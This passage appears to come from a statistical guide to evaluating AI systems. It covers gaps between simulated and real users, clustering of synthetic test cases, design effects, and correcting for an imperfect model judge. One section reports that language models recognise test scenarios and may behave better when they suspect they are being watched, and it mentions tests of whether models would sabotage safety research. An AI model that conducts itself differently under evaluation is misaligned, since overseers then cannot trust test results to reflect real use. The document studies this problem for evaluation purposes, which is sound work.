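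They also had people from four countries play the customers in 18 of the tasks. They grouped tasks by how many times the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, from zero to five, and chose three tasks from each of the six groups. The simulated success rate across the 18 tasks was therefore 50% by design. With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, only about five points less, but the difference within each group averaged 15 points. With people, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

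Part of that pattern comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. If the agent completes a task 20% of the time, it will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so the task may be placed in the group with a simulated success rate of zero. New runs with the same simulator would probably have raised that group's rate too.

The gap between simulated and real results also depended on who the users were. The agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated users, 50.6% with white participants who spoke Standard American English, and 39.4% with Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. A company that measured the gap on one group of users could badly underestimate it for another.

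The causes of failure differed as well. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones, and judged who was responsible for each failure. With simulated customers, the agent alone was responsible in 49% of failures and the customer in 40%. With real customers, the agent was responsible in 24% and the customer in 62%, because people misunderstood things or did only part of what they were asked to do. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes and might never learn how badly it coped with confused customers. For a medicines assistant, this could be the more important problem, since a parent may misread a label or forget to mention a child's weight.

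These are still not comparisons with real use, because the participants were following written instructions and had no order of their own to return. The automatic check is also open to dispute. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, participants counted as successes 71% of the conversations that failed the check.

### How many real cases it takes to show equivalence

Some researchers report that their synthetic cases match real ones. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice contradictions between the documents they are given. Their company logs contained only 27 usable contradictions, so they created another 282. On average, models recognised 36.0% of the natural contradictions and 32.2% of the synthetic ones (P = 0.12). The 95% confidence interval for the difference lay within the margin of ±20 percentage points that the researchers had set, so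 they declared the two kinds equivalent in difficulty.

A margin of 20 points is very wide here. If models recognise 32% of synthetic contradictions, it allows anything from 12% to 52% on natural ones. The best and worst of the 13 models in the study were only 26 points apart. The P value also comes from comparing models that were all tested on the same 27 natural contradictions, so it doesn't account for the chance that another 27 would have been harder or easier. For a single model with these recognition rates, the standard error of the difference is nearly 10 points. The 95% interval, from about 15 points worse on natural contradictions to 23 points better, extends beyond even the 20-point margin.

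The usual sample-size formula shows how many real cases would be enough. Suppose synthetic cases are so plentiful that their sampling error is negligible, and that the two true rates are equal. To have an 80% chance that the 95% interval falls inside a margin of m on both sides, an evaluator needs

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × p(1 − p) / m²

real cases, where p is the rate. The 1.28 replaces the usual 0.84 because the test can fail on either side. At a recognition rate of 33%, a 20-point margin takes about 58 natural contradictions, a 10-point margin 232 and a five-point margin 930.

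Miao and colleagues did not find equivalence on every measure. The share of an answer's claims that the documents supported was 14 points lower on the synthetic contradictions than on the real ones. An evaluator therefore has to show equivalence for the specific outcome their conclusion is about.

When failures are rare, checking that the synthetic failure rate matches the real one can take thousands of labelled real conversations, and a company that had those could estimate the real rate from them directly. If the medicines assistant fails in 1 conversation in 1,000, showing that the real and synthetic rates agree to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,500 real conversations. Showing only that the real rate is no more than 0.1 points higher takes about 6,200, using a one-sided 5% test.

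### A simulated breast-screening trial

*Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography Using an In Silico Imaging Trial* (Badano et al., 2018) describes VICTRE, a project that imitated a whole clinical trial entirely on computers. The original trial used real patients and radiologists to compare ordinary digital mammograms with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast. To repeat the comparison, the VICTRE team generated 2,986 virtual patients with a realistic mix of breast sizes and densities, inserted lesions into some of them, simulated the passage of X-rays and had software read the images.

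The outcome was the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that a reader gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen image with a lesion than to one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the simulation, tomosynthesis raised the AUC by 0.059, with a standard error of 0.006. The results for the two types of lesion can be set against the clinical trial:

| Change in AUC with tomosynthesis (standard error) | Simulated trial | Clinical trial |
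|---|---|---|
| Masses | +0.090 (0.008) | +0.065 (0.017) |
| Calcifications | +0.027 (0.004) | −0.047 (0.032) |

Badano and colleagues call the two trials consistent because both found that tomosynthesis helped more with masses than with calcifications. The two estimates for masses agree well, differing by 1.3 standard errors. The estimates for calcifications have opposite signs and differ by 2.3 standard errors. The clinical estimate is imprecise, so the simulated result may be correct, but the comparison doesn't confirm it.

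The VICTRE team had two advantages over someone testing a chatbot. They were estimating a difference between two machines, so some of the simulation's errors could cancel. They could also use well-understood physics to calculate how X-rays pass through tissue, whereas nobody has comparable equations for how a worried parent asks about paracetamol.

### Why realistic cases can still give wrong estimates

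When evaluators have no real results to compare against, they often check whether the synthetic cases look real. They may compare the length and tone of messages, or ask people to tell synthetic cases from real ones. Such checks can expose a bad generator, but passing them doesn't show that the estimate is right.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data from a climate-psychology experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Each participant had seen one of 11 messages or other interventions, or none. The experimenters had then measured participants' beliefs about climate change, support for climate policies and pro-environmental action. Three language models received each participant's profile and predicted these responses. Li and Ji measured the error in the predicted responses and, separately, the error in the predicted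 effect of each intervention.

The language models predicted individual responses almost as accurately as simple regression models fitted to human data, with average errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24. Their errors on the effects of the interventions were twice as large as the regression models' errors, at about 9 points compared with 4. Across countries, the correlation between errors on individual responses and errors on intervention effects was only 0.10.

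Suppose 50% of people support a policy, and a message raises that to 55%. One simulation predicts 70% and 75%, so it is wrong by 20 points both times but gets the five-point effect exactly right. Another predicts 52% and 53%, which is only two points off each time, but it puts the effect at one point instead of five.

Making simulated responses more realistic can make estimates of an intervention's effect worse. Li and Ji chose a prompting method by how well it reproduced the responses of people who had seen no intervention, as a researcher without experimental results would have to do. The chosen method, which gave the model examples from similar real respondents, increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For pro-environmental action, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8 points to 44. The models also seemed to overstate how closely people's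 actions follow their beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 in the human data but 0.39 in one model's simulated data with the original prompt.

With simulated customers too, more human behaviour did not always bring more accurate success rates. GPT-5.1 was closer than GPT-4o to human customers in its tone and in its reactions when a conversation went badly, but GPT-4o gave more accurate success rates. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also rewrote the prompt for GPT-5 mini to reflect what they had learned about real customers. In a small trial on 50 tasks, some of its behaviour became more human, but the average gap between its success rates and the human ones grew from 18 points to 29.

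Realism checks can also miss serious faults in a simulator. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) altered a simulated user's set-up to plant ten faults, including pursuing the wrong goal, approving broken work and favouring a particular agent. Sets of checks from three earlier studies caught five or six of the ten, and a fourth set, from the study with 451 people, caught none. All four missed the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranks. Some of the combined scores rose when the simulated user accepted broken work.

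Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built their own checks, which caught all ten faults, though they had designed them after seeing what the other checks missed. They also tried six simulators on 351 real work sessions. The simulator whose ranking of agents best matched a reference ranking was not the one that behaved most like the original users.

The medicines company could have the same trouble with the 2% of users who describe a tablet by its colour and shape. A generator could match real conversations in length, spelling and tone and still rarely produce such a description. A realism check is useful only if it measures whatever makes the assistant fail, and the company may not know what that is.

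### When a model recognises a test

Realism also matters because a language model may recognize that a case is artificial and behave differently, a problem with no close equivalent in blood tests. Researchers call the ability to recognize artificial cases *evaluation awareness*.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, well above chance but below the 0.92 of a human comparison group. Both people and models found tests easier to spot when the system was acting as an agent than when it was chatting.

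If a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, recognising one does no harm. But suppose the medicines assistant recognises 80% of the synthetic conversations as tests and never gives a harmful answer in those, but does in 1 in 1,000 of the rest. Its failure rate on the whole synthetic set is then 1 in 5,000. If real conversations never look like tests to it, its failure rate in use is 1 in 1,000, which is five times as high.

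Evaluators can check what a model writes for signs that it suspects a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety report published with the model, states that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated auditor. But a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Comparing transcripts with and without such remarks is also a poor way to estimate how suspicion affects behaviour, because the scenarios that prompt suspicion tend to be more extreme.

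A better experiment keeps the scenario the same and changes how readily the model recognises it as artificial. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal activity patterns associated with that recognition. Misbehaviour became somewhat more common in some tests, which suggests that the model's good conduct depended partly on recognising the scenarios as artificial. The evidence isn't conclusive, since suppressing internal activity can disturb a model in other ways.

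The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) used a version of Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Unprompted, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both models could distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked directly. A model that mentions testing less often may therefore still recognize a test.

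Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT traffic, removes many of the clues that reveal a test, because people wrote the messages for their own purposes. Replay helps less when another model imitates an agent's tools, since an implausible file or search result can reveal the test. After a limited release, the medicines company could mix real conversations with synthetic ones and ask the assistant to sort them. If the assistant can tell them apart, the company should check whether it answers the two kinds differently before relying on the failure rate on synthetic conversations.

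## Counting independent cases when many share an origin

Even if synthetic conversations matched real ones perfectly, the company would have fewer than 3,000 independent cases, because its 3,000 conversations come from 150 scenarios. If the assistant doesn't know that two particular tablets interact, it will probably fail on most of the 20 conversations about that pair, and the company will learn little from the failures after the first. A group of cases that share an origin, and so tend to pass or fail together, is a *cluster*.

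### Where the dependence comes from

Variations on a scenario are the most visible clusters. Questions generated from one leaflet also form a cluster, because a system that misreads the leaflet may get them all wrong. Near-duplicates are harder to spot. Two of the company's 150 scenarios may be the same idea with different names, so even 150 may be too high a count of independent cases.

Repeated answers to one question are a cluster too. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, puts 225 short scenarios to each model 30 times, with almost no randomness in the model's answers. Counting the 6,750 answers as independent would make the standard error about 5.5 times too small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses a test of Claude 2 in which Anthropic collected five answers to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts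 drew a response worse than a refusal. That result supports an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can draw such a response. The share of answers that are harmful matters more to users, but it can't be calculated because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were bad.

Kaur also warns against counting each message from an adaptive tester as a separate trial. Someone who sends a hundred messages, each based on the system's last reply, has run one trial. The same reasoning applies when Petri's auditor rewinds a conversation and tries again.

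### The design effect

Suppose a test has n cases in clusters of m, and each case scores 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Every score has the same variance, σ², and scores from different clusters are uncorrelated. The *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between the scores of two cases from the same cluster.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances between all pairs, counted in both directions. There are n variances of σ². Each case has m − 1 partners in its cluster, which adds n(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

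[nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance for independent cases. The second, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*, which the statistician Leslie Kish described for surveys in 1965. Dividing n by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate. When clusters differ in size, the average size is a reasonable substitute for m, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

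The company has 20 conversations per scenario. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9 and the 3,000 conversations give about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 10.5 and they give about as much as 290. Suppose the assistant leaves out a needed warning in 5% of the 3,000 conversations. The 95% confidence interval is 4.2% to 5.8% if the conversations are independent, 3.7% to 6.3% if ρ is 0.1, and 2.5% to 7.5% if ρ is 0.5.

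If one variation on a scenario fails, another variation on the same scenario fails with probability p + ρ(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate. When p is 5%, that probability is 14.5% if ρ is 0.1 and 52.5% if ρ is 0.5.

Measured correlations between cases with a shared origin vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated a correlation of 0.74 for maths problems made by changing the details in a template, but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. The company's correlation probably depends on what its variations change. Changing the tone leaves the medical question the same, while changing the drug tests different knowledge.

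The maths problems show how badly the usual interval can fail. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded how much a model's score moved from draw to draw. With 100 templates, the standard deviation was 2.7 points and the usual 95% interval contained the model's score on the whole pool 99% of the time. With ten templates and ten problems from each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points and the interval, no wider than before, contained the score 51% of the time. (The increase is larger than the formula predicts because 100 templates were a large part of a limited pool, which made the first estimate unusually precise.)

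### Standard errors from the clusters themselves

An evaluator who has the results doesn't need to know ρ. For each cluster, let D be its number of failures minus the number it would have at the overall failure rate. The *clustered standard error* is

√(D₁² + D₂² + … + Dₖ²) / n,

where k is the number of clusters. When cases in a cluster fail together, their deviations add up before the squaring, which makes the standard error larger.

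Suppose the assistant leaves out warnings in 150 of the 3,000 conversations, an average of one per scenario. If 50 scenarios have three failures each and the rest have none, D is 2 for 50 scenarios and −1 for the other 100. The standard error is √300/3,000, or 0.58 percentage points. If instead 15 scenarios have ten failures each, the standard error rises to √1,350/3,000, or 1.22 points. The ordinary formula gives 0.40 points in both cases.

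Miller computed clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains the same maths problems in ten languages. The square of the ratio of the clustered to the unclustered standard error is the design effect, and dividing the number of questions by it gives the effective sample size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Passages or problems | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Effective sample size |
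|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score.

Similar corrections can change which models look different. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) used a program to turn engineers' 118 rules about faulty equipment into thousands of multiple-choice questions, including 5,180 that ask for the best repair. Intervals based on rules were 3.2 times as wide as intervals based on questions, which makes the 5,180 questions equivalent to about 500 independent ones. The P value for the difference between the top two models rose from 0.15 to 0.51. They also report a correlation of 0.896 within rules, which would make the questions equivalent to only about 130 independent ones. That correlation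 looks too high, because their intervals and the spread in accuracy from rule to rule both imply a correlation of about 0.2.

Clustered standard errors need a fair number of clusters to be reliable. With ten templates, Qiu found that resampling whole templates, as Chandrahas's software does, gave an interval that contained the right score only 85% of the time. The ordinary interval, widened using a value of ρ from other data, contained it 93% of the time.

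The evaluator also has to decide which groups count as clusters. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro as clusters of about 859 questions each. For one pair of models, this raised the number of questions needed to detect the gap from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. The correlation within subjects was under 0.04, but it had a large effect because the clusters were so big. That correction makes sense if the claim covers subjects outside the benchmark, but if the claim is about those 14 subjects in fixed proportions, differences between subjects add no sampling error. Qiu showed this with another set of maths problems, where grouping by topic and difficulty seemed to produce strong clustering until every draw had the same mix of topics and difficulties. For the company, scenarios are clusters because another run of the generator would produce different ones. Its ten categories,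 such as children's doses, are not clusters if every test includes all ten in the same proportions.

### Planning for clusters

To plan a test with clusters, evaluators calculate how many independent cases they would need and multiply that number by the design effect. When two versions of a system answer the same cases, ρ is the correlation, among cases in the same cluster, between the differences in the two versions' results.

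The company needed about 2,500 independent conversations to show that a new version leaves out warnings at most one percentage point more often than the old one. With 20 variations per scenario and a ρ of 0.1, it needs about 7,200 conversations from 360 scenarios. With the 3,000 conversations it has, its chance of clearing an equally good version is 49%, compared with 86% if the conversations were independent. At a ρ of 0.5, the chance is 21%.

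New scenarios help much more than new variations. The variance of the mean can also be written as

(σ²/k) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

Adding scenarios raises k and shrinks the whole expression, while adding variations raises m and shrinks only the last term. Each scenario therefore counts as at most 1/ρ independent cases, however many variations it has. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) derives the same limit for a judge that rates one answer many times.

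| Scenarios × variations | Conversations | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.1 | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 × 20 | 3,000 | 1,034 | 286 |
| 150 × 40 | 6,000 | 1,224 | 293 |
| 300 × 20 | 6,000 | 2,069 | 571 |
| 600 × 5 | 3,000 | 2,143 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 × 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

At a ρ of 0.5, doubling the number of variations adds the equivalent of seven conversations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) takes this into account in planning a test of whether further training makes a model more self-interested. The test has 30 questions in six paraphrases each, and Kaplan counts the 30 questions, not the 180 paraphrases, as the independent units.

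Variations still make sense when scenarios are expensive, for instance because a pharmacist has to check each one. If a new scenario costs c times as much as one more conversation, the best number of variations per scenario is √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ). When c is 9, this gives nine variations if ρ is 0.1 and three if ρ is 0.5.

The company can't estimate ρ from a test in which no answer was flagged, but a more common fault, such as a missing warning, would give a rough estimate. Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources. With six, the predicted increase in the standard deviation ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high. Earlier results on the same test may be enough. For the programming tasks, Qiu could predict the increase for a typical new system from the published results of three others.

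Medical researchers face the same problem in *cluster-randomised trials*, which assign whole clinics to treatments instead of individual patients. They might do this to test a hand-washing routine, since a clinic's staff can't easily follow two at once. Patients at the same clinic share doctors and a neighbourhood, so their outcomes are correlated. With 20 clinics, 50 patients in each and a ρ of 0.05, the 1,000 patients give about as much information as 290 independent ones. Planners usually estimate ρ from a pilot, but most pilots are too small to do it well, according to simulations that Qiu cites.

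### What mixed models add

A *mixed model* jointly estimates the variation between questions and the variation between answers to the same question. In a simple version, the log-odds that a system answers a question correctly are a + u, where a is the system's ability and u is how easy the question is. The model treats each question's u as a random draw from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. If cases are clustered by scenario, an evaluator can add another random term for the scenario.

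NIST fitted such statistical models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. A set of language models averaged about 83% both on reading simple tables and on spotting invalid arguments. When asked the same question again, they answered more consistently on the table tasks than on the argument tasks, but their results varied more between table questions than between argument questions. Collecting more answers per question would therefore improve the precision of the argument score more than that of the table score, while adding questions would help the table score more.

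The mixed models can also give narrower intervals. For accuracy across similar questions on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST's intervals were widest with one answer per question, narrower with several, and narrowest with the mixed model. All three methods gave similar accuracy estimates.

The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, including the bell curve. If the medicines assistant fails almost every time on three scenarios and almost never on the other 147, a bell curve may describe the scenarios poorly and the narrow interval could be wrong. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data. But with only 150 scenarios, a check could easily miss a rare kind of scenario on which the assistant always fails.

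### The generator as a cluster

The 150 scenarios also share a generator, and usually a single prompt. Suppose failure rates vary across generators with a standard deviation of τ. If a result from one generator is used to estimate the average across generators, its variance is τ² plus the squared standard error. Adding scenarios reduces only the squared standard error. Data from one generator can't be used to estimate τ, so the usual interval omits it.

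A cluster-randomised trial with one clinic in each arm has the same weakness. However many patients it includes, it cannot separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of the clinic. An evaluator comparing two versions of a system can avoid this problem by running both on the same cases, but a single system's score has no such remedy. When Qiu drew all 40 programming tasks from one software project, intervals made by resampling projects never contained the overall score, because there was only one project to resample.

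The omission doesn't matter if the claim concerns only that generator's output. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade language learners, says that repeated runs of one prompt and one model support conclusions only about that pair. Broader claims require several of each. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates random variation from the effects of fixed choices, such as the model. Random variation averages out as cases and prompt wordings accumulate, but the effect of a fixed choice shows up only when researchers change it.

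With several generators, an evaluator can estimate τ. In the customer-service test by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent's success rates with four simulated customers were 67.0%, 67.8%, 71.3% and 75.9%. Their standard deviation is 4.1 points, and subtracting the noise between repeated runs gives an estimate of about 3.8 for τ. The average is 70.5%, with a standard error of 2.0 points. With only four values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from 64% to 77%.

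The spread is sometimes smaller. On *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test in which agents have to ask users for missing information, one agent's two scores varied across simulated users with standard deviations of only 2.2 and 1.4 points. *HAS-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents do better with human help, using four models to play the human. Help improved results with all four, though by different amounts.

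The choice of generator can matter more when the generator is also one of the models under test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write and score a translation test, mostly for languages with little online text. Averaged over four languages, each model scored highest on its own test. Part of this bias came from the scoring, and it was smaller when an independent program scored the translations. Each model's texts also had a recognisable style, resembling one another, even on different topics, more than they resembled the other models' texts.

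The company could replace its 150 scenarios with 3,000 separate ones, 600 from each of five generators, and divide each generator's share among three prompts. It would then see how much the failure rate depends on the generator and the prompt. It should report each generator's result as well as the average, particularly if one generator is the model behind the assistant.

Agreement between generators doesn't show that any of them is close to real use. They are not a random sample of possible generators, and models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. In their study with 451 people, Zhou and colleagues also scored how closely simulated customers resembled human ones, from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0. The simulators tended to err in the same direction, by being too cooperative. If all five of the company's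 generators nearly always name the drug, they may produce similar estimates of the assistant's failure rate and all miss the users who describe a tablet instead.

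## Correcting for errors in labels given by a model

With 3,000 separate scenarios from five generators, the company would have a more precise count of the conversations its judge flags. To estimate how many conversations are harmful, the company would still have to correct for the failures the judge misses and the good answers the judge flags.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists face this problem when they survey a population with an imperfect blood test. The usual solution is a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives as follows. Let p be the failure rate, S the judge's sensitivity and C its specificity. The judge flags a share S of the failures and a share 1 − C of the good answers, so the share of all cases it flags is

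f = Sp + (1 − C)(1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (f + C − 1) / (S + C − 1).

The formula breaks down when S + C = 1, because the judge then flags good answers as often as bad ones.

The rail company's judge missed one failure in five and raised no false alarms, so it flagged 2.4% of the synthetic conversations. Dividing by 0.8, the share of failures it caught, gives the true failure rate of 3% on those conversations. This is still below the 5% failure rate in real conversations, because correcting the labels doesn't correct for differences between synthetic and real conversations.

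The correction is much more fragile when failures are rare. Suppose the medicines assistant gives a harmful answer in 0.1% of conversations, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It correctly flags 0.09% of all conversations and wrongly flags another 1.00%, for a total of 1.09%. Only about one flag in twelve is a real failure, and the uncorrected failure rate is eleven times too high. The formula recovers the right answer by subtracting 1% from 1.089%, so a small mistake about the specificity ruins it:

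| Sensitivity used in the formula | Specificity used in the formula | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (correct) | 99% (correct) | 0.10% |
| 80% | 99% | 0.11% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 0.21% |
| 90% | 98.9% | −0.01% |

Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn that the formula often gives negative estimates. Researchers usually replace these with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a model to identify similar review comments, set the estimate to zero whenever the model flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs. That cut-off came from 3 false alarms among 94 dissimilar pairs, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 1% to 9%.

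Even an accurate judge's flags can be mostly wrong when unsafe responses are rare. *TAF-MED* (2026) compared a judge with physicians on 1,200 responses about medication. The judge caught 531 of 582 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 10 of the other 618, a specificity of 98.4%. With the same error rates, if only 1 response in 1,000 were unsafe, about 1 flag in 19 would be correct.

### Putting the judge's error rates into the interval

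Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set*, a group of cases that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this extra uncertainty. If the judge labels n test cases, and the calibration set contains m₁ failures and m₀ good answers, the variance of the corrected failure rate is approximately

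[f(1 − f)/n + p²S(1 − S)/m₁ + (1 − p)²C(1 − C)/m₀] / (S + C − 1)².

In simulations with 1,000 test cases and 200 human labels, the uncorrected interval almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected interval did about 95% of the time.

For the medicines assistant, suppose the judge labels 3,000 independent conversations and the calibration set has 100 failures and 2,000 good answers. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the standard error is 0.33 percentage points, over three times the failure rate. Judging an unlimited number of conversations would lower it only to 0.25 points, nearly all of which comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity. For a more common fault, such as a missing warning in 5% of conversations, the same judge and calibration set give a standard error of 0.55 points, which is small enough for the estimate to be useful.

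The formula also shows how to divide the human labels between failures and good answers. At a 5% failure rate, the most efficient calibration set for this judge has about one failure for every six good answers, and at 0.1% it has one for every 330. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each to get rough error rates, then using those rates to choose the split.

### When the judge flags nothing

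In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) report that an automated check flagged none of 100 conversations from their own company's food-ordering agent, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. When the judge flags nothing (f = 0), the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative whatever the sensitivity, so it can't show how many failures the judge missed. This result therefore requires a different calculation.

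The errors came only partly from the judge. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the automated check did not use these notes and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An evaluator therefore has to measure the sensitivity of the whole process that produces the final label.

If the company knows the judge's sensitivity, S, it can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, p. Suppose its 3,000 conversations were independent. If the judge flagged 0.1% of all such conversations, the chance of no flags in 3,000 would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the 95% upper bound on the share flagged is 0.1%. Whatever the specificity, that share is at least S × p, because false alarms can only add to it. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 0.1% divided by S.

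If the judge catches 80% of harmful answers, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%, and the company can no longer claim to meet its tolerance of 1 in 1,000. Some judges do far worse. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judges assessed model-written feedback on 366 incorrect school programs and recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback. If the company's judge caught only 25% of harmful answers, the bound would be 0.4%.

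### Too few failures to measure sensitivity

The company doesn't know its judge's sensitivity, so it has to estimate it from answers that pharmacists have checked. If 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful, pharmacists who read 10,000 random answers will find only about ten harmful ones. Suppose the judge caught eight of ten. The 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 44% to 97%. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, the company can allow a 2.5% chance of error in the sensitivity and 2.5% in the share flagged. Dividing the upper limit on the share flagged by the lower limit on sensitivity bounds the share of harmful answers at 0.123%/0.444, or 0.28%. If the judge had caught 80 of 100, the bound would be 0.17%.

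*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) had too few unsafe answers to estimate its judge's sensitivity precisely. On 120 clinical answers, the judge flagged 44% as unsafe, while most clinicians considered only 6.7% unsafe. The judge flagged every unsafe answer, but there were only about eight. The researchers then assembled 72 more answers using prompts likely to produce unsafe ones. They selected these answers without looking at the judge's labels, because using the labels would have biased the sensitivity estimate. Only eight of the 72 were unsafe, and the judge flagged seven of them, which is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from 47% to nearly 100%.

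Planting errors in correct records produces many more failures on which to test a judge. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) inserted eight kinds of error into correct records of a clinical agent's actions, making 416 faulty versions, and compared how six judges rated each faulty version and its original. This comparison exposes judges that flag everything. The only judge that missed dangerous medication overdoses was MedGemma, a model specialised for medicine. Like a case-control study, this method can rule out a poor judge but can't establish that a judge is good enough to use.

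### A test for certifying a system with an imperfect judge

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a pass-or-fail test. As in a non-inferiority trial, the test starts from the hypothesis that the system is unacceptable, meaning that its failure rate is at or above a tolerance t, and certifies the system only if the data reject that hypothesis. The aim is to keep the chance of certifying an unacceptable system to at most 5%.

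Suppose the company will tolerate missing warnings in 5% of conversations. Pharmacists label a random sample of 1,250 conversations and find 50 failures. The judge labels the same conversations and flags 45 of the 50 failures and 12 of the 1,200 good answers, so its estimated sensitivity is 90% and its estimated specificity is 99%.

The company next converts the tolerance into a share of flags. If the assistant failed exactly 5% of the time, the judge would flag 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.05, or 5.45%, of its answers. Call this t′. The observed share has to fall below t′ by enough to rule out luck, so the threshold for passing is

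t′ − 1.645 × √[t′(1 − t′)/n + t²S(1 − S)/m₁ + (1 − t)²C(1 − C)/m₀].

The three terms under the root are the variances due to the limited number of judged conversations, uncertainty in the sensitivity and uncertainty in the specificity. With 3,000 judged conversations, the threshold is 4.56%.

That is also the share the judge would flag, on average, if the assistant really failed 4% of the time, so such an assistant would pass only about half of the time. More conversations or better knowledge of the judge would help:

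| Evidence | Chance that an assistant with a 4% failure rate passes |
|---|---|
| 1,250 human labels, no judge | 49% |
| 1,250 human labels and 3,000 judged conversations | 50% |
| 1,250 human labels and 30,000 judged conversations | 78% |
| 3,000 judged conversations, exact error rates | 71% |
| 30,000 judged conversations, exact error rates | nearly 100% |

Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from estimating the judge's error rates the "oracle gap". A larger calibration set narrows the gap, as does reliable prior knowledge of the range of those error rates.

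They also derive when the judge is worth using at all. With plenty of judged cases and a large calibration set, the test has more power than the human labels alone if

(S + C − 1)² > [t²S(1 − S)/p + (1 − t)²C(1 − C)/(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)].

For missing warnings, with a tolerance t of 5% and a true rate p of 4%, the left side is 0.79 and the right side is 0.39, so the judge helps. A judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would not help, because the left side would be 0.56 and the right side 1.42. For harmful answers, with a tolerance of 0.1% and a true rate of 0.05%, even the better judge does not help, because the left side is 0.79 and the right side is 20. It would need a specificity of about 99.98% to help. The company would do better to ignore the judge and use the pharmacists' labels directly.

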